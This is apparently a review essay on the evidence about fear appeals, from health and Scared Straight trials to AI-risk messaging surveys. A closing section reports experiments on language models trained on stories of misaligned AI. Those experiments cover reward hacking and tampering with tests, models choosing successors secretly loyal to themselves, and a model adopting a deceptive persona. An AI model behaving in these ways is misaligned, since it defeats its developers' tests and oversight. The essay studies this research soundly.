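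Low efficacy also meant different things in the reviews. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared messages that mentioned efficacy with messages that didn't. But people who read a message that leaves out the remedy rely on what they already believe, and most smokers already know that quitting would help. Peters and colleagues wanted experiments that deliberately changed efficacy, which researchers often do by telling some participants that the remedy is difficult or unreliable. Five of the experiments listed by Tannenbaum and colleagues show why this difference could matter. The numbers are the effect of a more frightening message, in standard deviations.

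| Recommended act | People in each comparison | Efficacy low or not mentioned | Efficacy high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seek help for bulimia | 22 | −0.60 (low) | 1.40 |
| Use condoms | 30 | −0.19 (low) | 0.76 |
| Quit smoking | 277–278 | −0.01 (low) | 0.81 |
| Get a tetanus vaccine | 45–47 | 0.59 (not mentioned) | 0.52 |
| Take exercise | 40 | 1.42 (not mentioned) | 1.22 |

In the bulimia experiment, the low-efficacy message warned that talking to a stranger would probably be difficult. In the condom experiment, it said that people can catch HIV even when they use a condom. Fear did no good with either message. In the last two rows, the weaker message left efficacy out, and fear worked about as well with that message as with the stronger one.

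Five experiments could easily mislead, but Bigsby and Albarracín checked the same distinction across 158 comparisons and 19,736 people. Fear appeals that told people the remedy worked had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those that did not discuss whether it worked. Appeals that disparaged the remedy still had an effect of 0.23, so undermining it did less damage than the table suggests. Telling people that the recommended action would be difficult came closer to cancelling the effect of fear (0.09, not distinguishable from zero), though only ten comparisons tested this.

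Bigsby and Albarracín also found that reassuring people about their own abilities made no difference. The effect was 0.29 with such reassurance and 0.31 without. Witte's model holds that people must believe both that the remedy works and that they can carry it out, but in these data only the claim that the remedy works seems to help. This result is uncertain, because experimenters nearly always vary the two together. Bigsby and Albarracín found only one experiment, the one on exercise, that varied them independently and measured intentions or behaviour.

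Despite their different conclusions, both reviews found that a frightening message works better when people have confidence in the remedy. Without that confidence, Peters and colleagues expect no benefit, while Tannenbaum and colleagues expect a smaller one. Neither review found that frightening health messages usually lead to more of the unhealthy behaviour.

### Fear, intentions and behaviour

Researchers and health organisations still disagree about whether fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* cites a 2018 paper in which Kok and colleagues argued that they work only in very rare cases, along with seven published comments on that paper. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, an American prevention group, thinks them ineffective.

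Recent studies, like earlier ones, have mostly found clear effects on what people think but little evidence about what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review, covers 54 articles, 42 of them published since 2020. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions and made people more likely to look for information or recommend vaccination to others. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and the two groups were equally likely to get the injection.

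Frightening messages do not always change even people's intentions. *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* randomly assigned women to read articles about COVID-19 that differed in how threatening they were and how much they said about efficacy. The more threatening articles did not strengthen readers' intentions to follow protective measures. Most people had already heard a lot about the virus by then, so one more article may have added little. Further warnings about AI could also add little once such warnings become familiar.

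Research on road safety shows that frightening people does not necessarily change their behaviour. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a review of 13 experiments, found that threatening messages made people much more afraid. But in Tannenbaum and colleagues' review, fear appeals about driving had an average effect of only 0.11, which could easily be zero. The driving review discusses a possible explanation from the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues, which is that fear may mainly teach people lessons for later instead of directly causing them to act. For example, a driver who frightens himself on a bend may learn not to overtake there.

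A frightening message can also strengthen the wrong belief. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment in which Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed people pictures of children with diseases that vaccines prevent. The pictures were meant to make the risk of not vaccinating more vivid, but they increased belief in the false claim that vaccines cause autism, perhaps because pictures of sick children remind parents of dangers to children that they already worry about. A story about a lethal AI might similarly remind an official of a danger he already worries about, such as a foreign rival.

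### Scared Straight

The best evidence that a frightening warning can increase the behaviour it warns against comes from American prisons. In the 1970s, inmates serving long sentences at Rahway State Prison in New Jersey began meeting teenagers who had been in trouble with the law or seemed likely to be. The inmates described prison life, including assault and rape, in the most frightening terms they could. A 1978 documentary, *Scared Straight!*, made the programme famous, and other states copied it.

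Petrosino and colleagues (2013), in *"Scared Straight" and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, reviewed nine trials from 1967 to 1992 that assigned 946 young people, at random or nearly so, to visit a prison or not. In the seven trials that reported later offences in a form the reviewers could combine, the visits raised the odds of offending by a factor of about 1.7. If 30 out of 100 teenagers would have offended without a visit, about 42 would offend after one.

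The most alarming result came from the trial at Rahway itself, where 41 per cent of the teenagers who visited committed a new offence within six months, compared with 11 per cent of those who did not visit. But the trial included only 81 teenagers, and some of the agencies that referred them did not follow the random assignment. The combined result of all the trials is more trustworthy, though all of them are decades old and most were small.

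Pappas and Dent (2021), in *The 40-year debate*, combined the results of 48 reviews and found that the average programme for young offenders slightly reduced reoffending, so something about these visits in particular must have done the damage. One possible explanation, based on Witte's model, is that the inmates made prison terrifying without giving the teenagers any practical help in staying out of it. Some may have broken the law to show that they were not afraid. The visits may also have given teenagers the impression that adults already saw them as future prisoners, which would be a self-fulfilling prophecy of Merton's kind. Or fear may have had little to do with it, and the harm may have come from putting delinquent teenagers together in a group and introducing them to impressive criminals.

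The trials compared a visit with no visit, so they cannot show which explanation is right or whether fear caused the harm. This limits how far Scared Straight supports the case against AI warnings. Scared Straight does show that well-meant, frightening programmes can do harm, and that people can believe in them for years without noticing it.

### Climate doom

Climate change resembles AI risk more than smoking or burglary does, because no individual can prevent it alone. Feinberg and Willer (2011) argued in *Apocalypse Soon?* that dire warnings about climate change can backfire by contradicting people's belief that the world is just. Someone who needs to believe in a fair world may find it easier to doubt the science than to accept that innocent children will suffer for their parents' emissions.

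In the first experiment, 97 students read an article about global warming that ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions. Among students who strongly believed in a just world, the apocalyptic ending led to more scepticism than the hopeful one. In the second experiment, 45 people unscrambled sentences suggesting either that the world is just or that it isn't, then watched alarming videos about global warming. Those given the just-world sentences were more sceptical afterwards and less willing to reduce their own carbon emissions.

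The idea is plausible, but the evidence is thin. An experiment with 45 people split into two groups has a good chance of detecting an effect only if it is larger than about 0.8 standard deviations, nearly three times the average effect of a fear appeal. In the first experiment, the hopeful article was less frightening and also offered a remedy, so the result may be another case of efficacy making a message more persuasive. Everyone in the second experiment watched alarming videos, so it could not show that such videos are worse than no message at all.

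*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested a doom message alongside ten other interventions in a far larger trial, although it was not a direct replication. The trial randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of the 11 interventions or to a control group that read a passage from Dickens's *Great Expectations*. The doom message described the terrible consequences of climate change and was meant to arouse negative emotions. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share climate information on social media, and effort on a tedious number-spotting task that earned real trees for a planting charity.

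The doom message increased people's willingness to share information by 12.1 per cent, the most of the 11 interventions. Making climate change feel closer to home strengthened belief most (by 2.3 per cent), and writing a letter to someone in a future generation increased policy support most (by 2.6 per cent). None of the interventions increased tree planting, and several, including the doom message, reduced it. The effects were small overall, and people already sceptical about climate change hardly responded.

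People in the trial shared the frightening message more readily than any other, but it made them slightly less willing to do dull work for the cause. How widely a warning spreads is therefore a poor guide to how much it gets people to do. If AI scenarios have the same effect, the most famous ones will not necessarily be the ones that lead to costly precautions. The trial offers little support for the stronger claim that frightening messages make people stop believing in the danger. But it can't rule out Feinberg and Willer's effect among people who strongly believe in a just world, because that group could become more sceptical without changing the average much.

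The fear-appeal reviews also suggest that environmental warnings have weak effects. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.06 for environmental and social topics, compared with 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who included effects on attitudes, found an average of 0.24 for environmental and social topics. The large effects come mainly from warnings about dangers to the reader's own body.

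### From personal health to AI policy

Health campaigns usually recommend something that the reader can do alone and that has been shown to work, such as getting an injection. Most people who read a warning about AI cannot do anything comparable. They can vote, protest or write to a legislator, but the danger will fall only if governments or companies act. A reader may believe that an international treaty would work and that she can write a letter, but still doubt that enough other people will write one. Neither kind of efficacy in Witte's model fully covers this doubt, which is closer to the uncertainty about a rival's restraint in the assurance game.

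Witte classed angry protests by people who live next to a nuclear reactor as reactance, a way of managing fear. But if only the government can close the reactor, protesting may be the most practical thing its neighbours can do about the danger. Researchers who applied her categories to AI unchanged could mistake political action for denial.

The finding about response efficacy probably carries over best to AI warnings. Warnings of several kinds work better when they include a remedy that the audience believes in, and nothing about AI suggests that its audience would be an exception. But the writer needs a remedy to offer, and experts disagree about what would make advanced AI safe. The Slowdown ending of *AI 2027* depends on decisions by a president and a few people at one company. Readers in those positions may see something they could do, but other readers may conclude only that the decision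 is not theirs to make.

We can learn little from the health experiments about those few readers, who matter most. The average participant in Tannenbaum and colleagues' samples was 23 years old, and many were students. None of the recommended acts resembled delaying a product worth billions. The closest match for an AI researcher may be the category with the negative average, since a warning of extinction mentions death and may include a call for him to stop the work he is proudest of. That average was too uncertain to support a prediction, but it is a reason not to assume that the overall figure of 0.29 applies to him.

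The experiments also don't test the response that critics of AI warnings fear most, which is a government racing to build the technology before its rival does. In a typical health study, the researchers choose the remedy and check whether people adopt it, but a government that reads a catastrophe scenario can choose its own. In Witte's terms, racing would be danger control, because the government takes the threat seriously and believes it can do something about it. A high sense of efficacy would then make matters worse. Telling officials that their country can win might prevent fatalism but also encourage racing, so for AI it matters which remedy a warning makes believable.

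## Experiments on messages about AI risk

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers have begun to test the effects of warnings about AI. Most have run survey experiments, which show randomly assigned groups different texts and compare their answers. We now know a fair amount about how reading one frightening article affects ordinary people's opinions, but almost nothing about how it affects government ministers or the heads of AI laboratories.

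### Doom headlines and present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar* quotes their conclusion: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The complaint rests on the assumption that concern is limited, so that readers who worry about extinction worry less about deepfakes or biased software. Such distraction would be a harm caused by the warnings even if it did not change the chance of catastrophe.

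Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, looked for this effect in three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All the participants were American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about immediate harms and another about benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ only in content. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses, publishing them before collecting any data so that they could not choose them afterwards to suit the results.

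The doom headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale (0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third). They did not lower ratings for immediate harms, as they would have if they had distracted people from those harms. Those ratings rose by 0.18 in the first experiment, though there were only weak signs of a rise in the third. Even after reading the doom headlines, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential harm.

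One result did favour the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read the doom headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and even if none were true, three or four would pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance. Once they adjusted for the number of tests, this result narrowly missed significance. When they repeated the measurement with 4,800 new people, those who had read the doom headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

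These experiments are good evidence that worrying about one danger need not reduce a person's worry about another. But participants rated each danger separately, so they never had to choose between them, as editors do when filling a front page or officials do when dividing a research budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves the question open for institutions. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones.

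The claim that warnings distract institutions would also need its own evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that ChatGPT may have caused the boom in AI investment, which may then have caused the concern about extinction. To show that talk of extinction caused the hype, researchers would first have to rule out this possibility.

### Fear, hope and a single victim

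For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a version of an article explaining that future AI could cause a catastrophe if someone misuses it or it escapes control. The fear version focused on the dangers, the hope version described promising work to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from one to the other.

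The fear article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9 per cent rated the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2 per cent of the control group, and the share who rated it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. The article also produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in certain AI development.

It had no such advantage when Roniger asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support for the agency. Support was highest among readers of the hope article, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. Readers of the hope article were more confident that regulation would work and found the article more credible. That fits the finding from health research that a frightening message works better with a remedy people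 believe in, which is the best-supported part of Witte's model.

People who felt more hopeful supported a pause less, perhaps because they thought there was less need to stop if capable people were already working on the problem. Someone campaigning for a pause and someone campaigning for a regulator might therefore need different articles, even if they agreed about the danger.

Roniger found little sign of fatalism. People who read either the fear article or the hope article expressed a stronger intention than the control group to look for more information about AI risk and to talk to others about it. These effects were small, and Roniger measured only intentions.

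Roniger also used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the articles could explain the differences. She assigned the articles at random but not the emotions, which she measured afterwards, so she can't be sure that fear itself persuaded readers. She says she tested too many things without robust hypotheses. When a campaigner asked what his organisation should do differently, she replied that she found it hard to make solid recommendations from this study alone.

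An earlier experiment suggests that words matter more than pictures. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues found that people who read a text describing AI as a Pandora's box supported it less than people who read one describing it as social progress. Pictures, including some of menacing AIs from films, had no effect by themselves, though they did alter the effect of the texts.

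Another experiment varied how stories described the victims of AI. Its 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, rated their concern about AI before and after reading a short story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one with statistics on the scale of the problem. All the stories raised concern, but those about a single victim raised it more, which the researchers attributed to their vividness. The most effective story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was the only one not taken from the news. This suggests that invented harm can worry people as much as real harm when the story is about a particular victim. A scenario in which everyone dies has no single victim unless the writer creates one.

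### Whether a nearer date frightens people more

*AI 2027* has a near date in its title, and a danger due next year ought to be more frightening than one due in a generation. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a March 2024 experiment in which political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to become capable of replacing workers in many professions, from software engineering to nursing. The forecast date was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A control group received no date.

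Only the forecast for 2060 significantly increased worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. None of the dates made much difference to support for government responses such as retraining or a universal basic income.

The safest conclusion is that the date of the forecast hardly mattered. Finding an effect only for 2060 doesn't show that distant forecasts frighten people more than near ones, because two effects of almost the same size can fall on either side of the significance threshold. UC Merced also reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with an effect only for 2060 unless all the effects were small.

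The result may not last if credibility was the reason for it, because a forecast that AI will be able to replace most professionals by 2030 probably sounds less outlandish now than it did in March 2024. The experiment was about jobs, and people may respond differently to a predicted date for the end of the world.

### What people say would move them

Some campaigners who take extinction seriously think it's the wrong subject for a public campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, based partly on a survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three each about jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of the 15 questions showed four messages, and respondents chose which would be most likely and which least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition.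 The average respondent saw each message about three times.

Jobs and children ranked highest of the six themes, and existential risk ranked last. Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk ranked fourth.

Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling. It stops people from rating everything highly, so it's good for finding out which message they prefer, but it doesn't measure how a message changes what they do. Suppose that 2 people in 100 would write to their representative after reading nothing, 9 after reading about extinction and 12 or more after reading about any of the other themes. Extinction would come last even though it had more than quadrupled the number of letters. It would also come last if it produced no letters. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to count the letters and include a group that reads nothing.

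The respondents were also predicting their own behaviour. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Jobs, the winning theme, may therefore lead to less political action than its score suggests. Each theme had only three messages, so one clumsy sentence could also distort the ranking. A message about an AI therapist did lower the average for mental health.

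Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI risk, and their co-authors include a member of the campaign agency Blue State. They had an interest in finding a message that campaigners could use, but no obvious interest in existential risk coming last. They hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to audits and safety tests that also guard against catastrophe.

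They explain the ranking by suggesting that people avoid reminders of death, struggle to imagine exponential growth and can't relate an AI takeover to their own lives. They think the difficulty with exponential growth makes *AI 2027* feel unrealistic to the public. But they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to AI messages. Roniger's readers became more concerned after reading the fear article, as did Hoes and Gilardi's after reading the doom headlines. Reading about extinction may therefore change people's minds even if the subject is unpopular.

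### Before and after a lecture

In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. After the talk, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for 35 minutes, asking him to explain his views and raising counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who took the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

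The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 50 to 70 per cent. This exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

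Without a control group, we can't separate the effect of the arguments from the pressure to agree with a speaker in the room. Soares also helped evaluate his own talk. The audience was unusual, since 93 per cent agreed before he began that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their answer of 70 per cent was based on the question's premise that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so it was not a forecast of what would actually happen.

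The share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent after the talk. People who had just decided that nothing could be done would have had little reason to answer that way, so the talk does not seem to have caused immediate despair, at least among people who had chosen to spend an evening on the subject.

*Effective AI Outreach* asked people whether material about catastrophic risks had changed their views. After spending an average of three minutes on it, 79 per cent reported that they had become more concerned, and 80 per cent that they had become more supportive of federal regulation. This method is weaker than the one used in the Harvard survey, which asked people for their views on two occasions and calculated the change from their answers. People asked whether a text has changed their minds can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes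 for.

### From intending to signing

Few of these studies gave people a chance to act. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) offered 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy the chance to sign a real petition on Change.org. In October and early November 2024, they randomly assigned people to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or none. In the optimistic statement, the politician said that AI and automation would create jobs and promised to promote them. In the pessimistic one, the politician said that they would destroy jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two.

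At least in the short term, the pessimistic statement about jobs made people 6.7 percentage points more likely to want politicians to intervene. In the control group, 64 per cent wanted this.

The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced people's willingness to sign any petition by about three percentage points, while the pessimistic one had no significant effect. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI makes people less likely to mobilise, but their data support this only for the optimistic and balanced statements.

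Almost 43 per cent of participants said they would sign a petition, and about 3 per cent did. Even if everyone who signed had said they would, only about one in fourteen of those who said so followed through. The link appeared only on the last screen of the survey, which may account for part of the gap. Battiston and colleagues could count how many readers of each statement clicked on the link to Change.org, but they could not match signatures to statements, so they could not tell whether the warning changed how many people signed.

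About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences in policy preferences between the groups. By then, Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had fallen, so participants had other major news to think about. People might remember warnings of extinction longer than a politician's statement about jobs, but none of these experiments measured this.

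### Messages about a race with China

Critics worry most about AI warnings that use race framing, which describes AI development as a contest that one country or company must win. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports an early test of this framing, which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in 2019. Every participant first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read a short news article. One version quoted an American security official and said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead. The other two warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other quoting Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

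Only the Musk article, which warned about an AI race, clearly changed opinions. GovAI reports that it reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27 per cent. The nationalist article made little difference.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The Hawking article gave much the same warning without a clear effect, so the result may be partly due to Musk's name or to chance. More importantly, the control group had also read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment shows only the effect of a further message on people who had just read about a race. It can't show how the idea of a race affects people who would not otherwise have thought of it.

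Participants did not treat competing and cooperating with China as opposites. Of those who wanted to cooperate, even if America lost some advantages, 29 per cent also wanted to invest more in military AI, even if that made the arms race worse. The two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). The Musk article made participants more likely to see the policies as alternatives, and GovAI concluded that a message about the dangers of an arms race has to explain the trade-off between them.

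A later poll suggests the opposite. America's New Majority Project, a partisan polling organisation, asked Americans the same question about AI policy before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. The second time, 33 per cent preferred policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, which the organisation called a "14% increase", apparently meaning 14 percentage points.

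This is closer to the effect that critics describe, but the poll had no control group that answered twice without hearing about China. People who are asked the same question again straight after a prompt may assume that the pollster expects a new answer. Even after the prompt, two-thirds of respondents did not choose the fastest possible development. It may be more worrying that 74 per cent did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. In the assurance game, a player with so little confidence in its rival would race, but the respondents were members of the public, who do not decide whether to build AI.

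### Leading China or staying safe

Polls can measure existing support for racing, but not the effect of race framing. The results depend heavily on how pollsters ask the question. In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked adults how important it was for the United States to lead the world in developing AI (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports answers to a similar question on a scale from 0 to 10. The polling firm Change Research made voters choose whether stricter rules for AI were worth the possible loss of America's lead, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026).

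| Poll | Respondents | Trade-off in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | 2,000 adults | None | 72% rated US leadership 6 or higher out of 10 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | None | 43% called US leadership extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important |
| Change Research (Swartz), April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules or the lead over China | A majority chose stricter rules |

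RAND's 72 per cent looks much more hawkish than Pew's 43, but most of the difference may come from which answers each organisation counted. Pew's figure rises to 77 per cent if we add the people who said that leadership was "somewhat" important. RAND took its figures as a resounding yes to the question of whether the public sees AI as a contest that America must win, but an answer of 6 out of 10 is weak evidence of such a strong view.

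Neither question mentioned a trade-off. When Change Research included one in its March 2025 survey, a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive. A majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. These answers are consistent, because voters can want the lead without being willing to give up stricter rules for it.

The forced choice was also slanted, because voters had to accept only that America might *potentially* lose its lead, a mild description of what opponents of regulation fear. A question about Chinese weapons overtaking American ones would probably have received a different answer, as the prompt from America's New Majority Project did. Poll sponsors also choose the questions. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition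 of creative organisations. The poll found more support for restrictions on AI and for copyright protection than for the view that America must lead China in technology. An earlier poll reported by TIME also found most voters sceptical of racing China without regulation at home.

A conjoint experiment avoids some of these problems by asking people to assess packages of rules whose features vary at random, so the conclusions do not depend on a single question. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method in seven countries, including the United States and China. On average, people favoured safety over innovation and international regulation over national regulation. People who thought AI very risky were more likely to support regulation, but this does not show that making people more afraid would increase their support.

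In Pew's survey, 36 per cent of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI than the United States, and only 12 per cent thought the reverse. The forced-choice polls suggest that believing the country is behind is not enough to make the public demand speed. Politicians and companies may still race and cite China as the reason, but there is little sign here that voters are pushing them to do it.

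### Decision-makers, time and behaviour

None of these experiments set out to sample the officials, executives and researchers who would decide whether to race. The responses of the ten self-described experts at Harvard are weak evidence that such people may react differently from newcomers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning more might make them worry more, but it is equally possible that people who already worry go on to read about safety while others don't. A survey of opinions can't separate these explanations, but an experiment with laboratory staff could. Researchers could give half of the staff a catastrophe scenario, then ask everyone, in confidence, how likely a rival was to hold back and whether they would favour delaying their own next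 model.

Most of these studies took their measurements right after people finished reading, and the opinions that Battiston and colleagues checked again had returned to normal within about two months. Outside experiments, though, people usually hear warnings repeatedly. Even the control groups had already seen years of headlines about AI, so the experiments measure the effect of one more message, not of all the messages so far. Repetition might build lasting fear or make people stop listening, and a survey that lasts a few minutes can't measure either effect.

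The only real action that researchers counted was signing a petition, which requires almost no sacrifice. A scientist who leaves a well-paid job, a company that postpones a model, or a government that pays for a crash programme gives up far more. The most consequential of these decisions involve too few people to divide into treatment and control groups.

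## Experiments on language models trained on stories of dangerous AI

Language models are easier to experiment on than ministers or company heads, because researchers can train several copies of a model on text that differs only in how it portrays AI, then compare how the copies behave. They have used this method to test whether models trained on warnings about AI come to act as the warnings describe.

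### How a description can affect behaviour

Developers build a language model in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the internet. The collection includes AI safety research, news about AI and decades of science fiction. During post-training, developers turn this predictor into a useful assistant by rewarding the kinds of answers they want, often including correct solutions to mathematics or programming problems.

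After pretraining, a model can continue a text in the voice of almost any character. If a developer tells it that it is an AI assistant, it predicts how an AI assistant would act, and it can draw on everything it has learned about AIs, even without an example to copy. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on sentences such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it replied in German.

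In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025), Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that warnings might work in the same way. He thought that if a powerful model is trained to predict a blog post about how powerful models will probably have bad goals, it becomes more likely to adopt bad goals. He wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models, compare remedies on a small scale, and then persuade a large company to try the best ones. He later told Transformer that the problem was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

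Turner also noticed that much of the misbehaviour seen in AI models closely resembles what safety researchers had already described online. Those researchers may have predicted well, they may find only what they look for, or the models may have learned from the predictions. Claude 4 is a good candidate for the last explanation. Anthropic reported that it sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's earlier research, probably because its training data included published transcripts from that research. But those transcripts were more like examples of deception than warnings about it.

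### Documents about cheating

Hu, Wright and colleagues reported an Anthropic experiment in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for instance by tampering with the tests that check a program. The researchers generated two sets of documents about an invented world, one in which Claude cheats whenever it can and one in which it never does. The documents discussed cheating but contained no examples of it.

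The researchers trained pretrained models on the documents, then gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat. In one of the most capable models, the documents about a cheating Claude raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent, while those about an honest Claude lowered it to 3.5 per cent. A second model showed a similar pattern. There were exceptions, including one model that did not cheat more after training on the documents about a cheating Claude. Attempts to tamper with tests rose from 0.02 to 0.09 per cent of cases but remained very rare.

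Realistic post-training removed almost all the increase in deception and test tampering. Milder forms of cheating remained slightly more common, though some of these differences may have been due to chance. In another experiment, the researchers post-trained the models until they showed little sign of seeking rewards, then put them in a setting that rewarded cheating. All of them cheated more, but those trained on documents about a cheating Claude reasoned about maximising reward far more often. The documents may therefore have left a tendency that post-training hid but did not remove.

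Hu and colleagues asked readers to treat the results like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting. They used up to 150 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), all placed at the end of pretraining, which made it far more prominent than warnings scattered across the internet. The documents also described Claude by name, whereas few catastrophe scenarios name a real model.

### Adding and removing text about AI

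In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a fuller test. They trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than the leading commercial models have. Each model trained on about 550 billion tokens, but the text about AI differed. One model trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For other models, the researchers added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and behaved either badly or well.

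The test had 4,174 questions, each offering a choice between a misaligned action and an acceptable one. One question came from the passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 designs its successor. The model had to choose between a successor faithful to the developers' specification and one secretly loyal to the model itself. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. The researchers wrote no documents about the other 1,503 so they could check whether any effect extended to new situations.

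This table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column is for models that the researchers had told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI in training | Covered situations, before post-training | New situations, before post-training | Covered situations, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
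| Stories of bad AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Stories of bad AI added only in the last tenth | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Stories of good AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Removing discussion of AI from the training text reduced misaligned choices by 14 percentage points before post-training and 6 points after it. This is the most direct evidence that existing text makes models behave worse, but it doesn't show that warnings are the cause. The filter removed general discussion of AI as well as villains such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Part of the gap may come from the test itself. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, and the model trained on ordinary text was the most likely to favour an option because of its position. A model that always chose the first option would make the misaligned choice 50 per cent of the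 time whatever its values, so this bias would have raised the model's score.

Adding stories of AI behaving badly throughout pretraining had a small effect on the model's behaviour in situations the stories covered and none in new ones. After post-training, this model behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. If so, some warnings in the training data might help. But when the researchers added the stories only near the end of pretraining, using about a tenth as much text, the model remained more than 8 points worse than the ordinary one after post-training.

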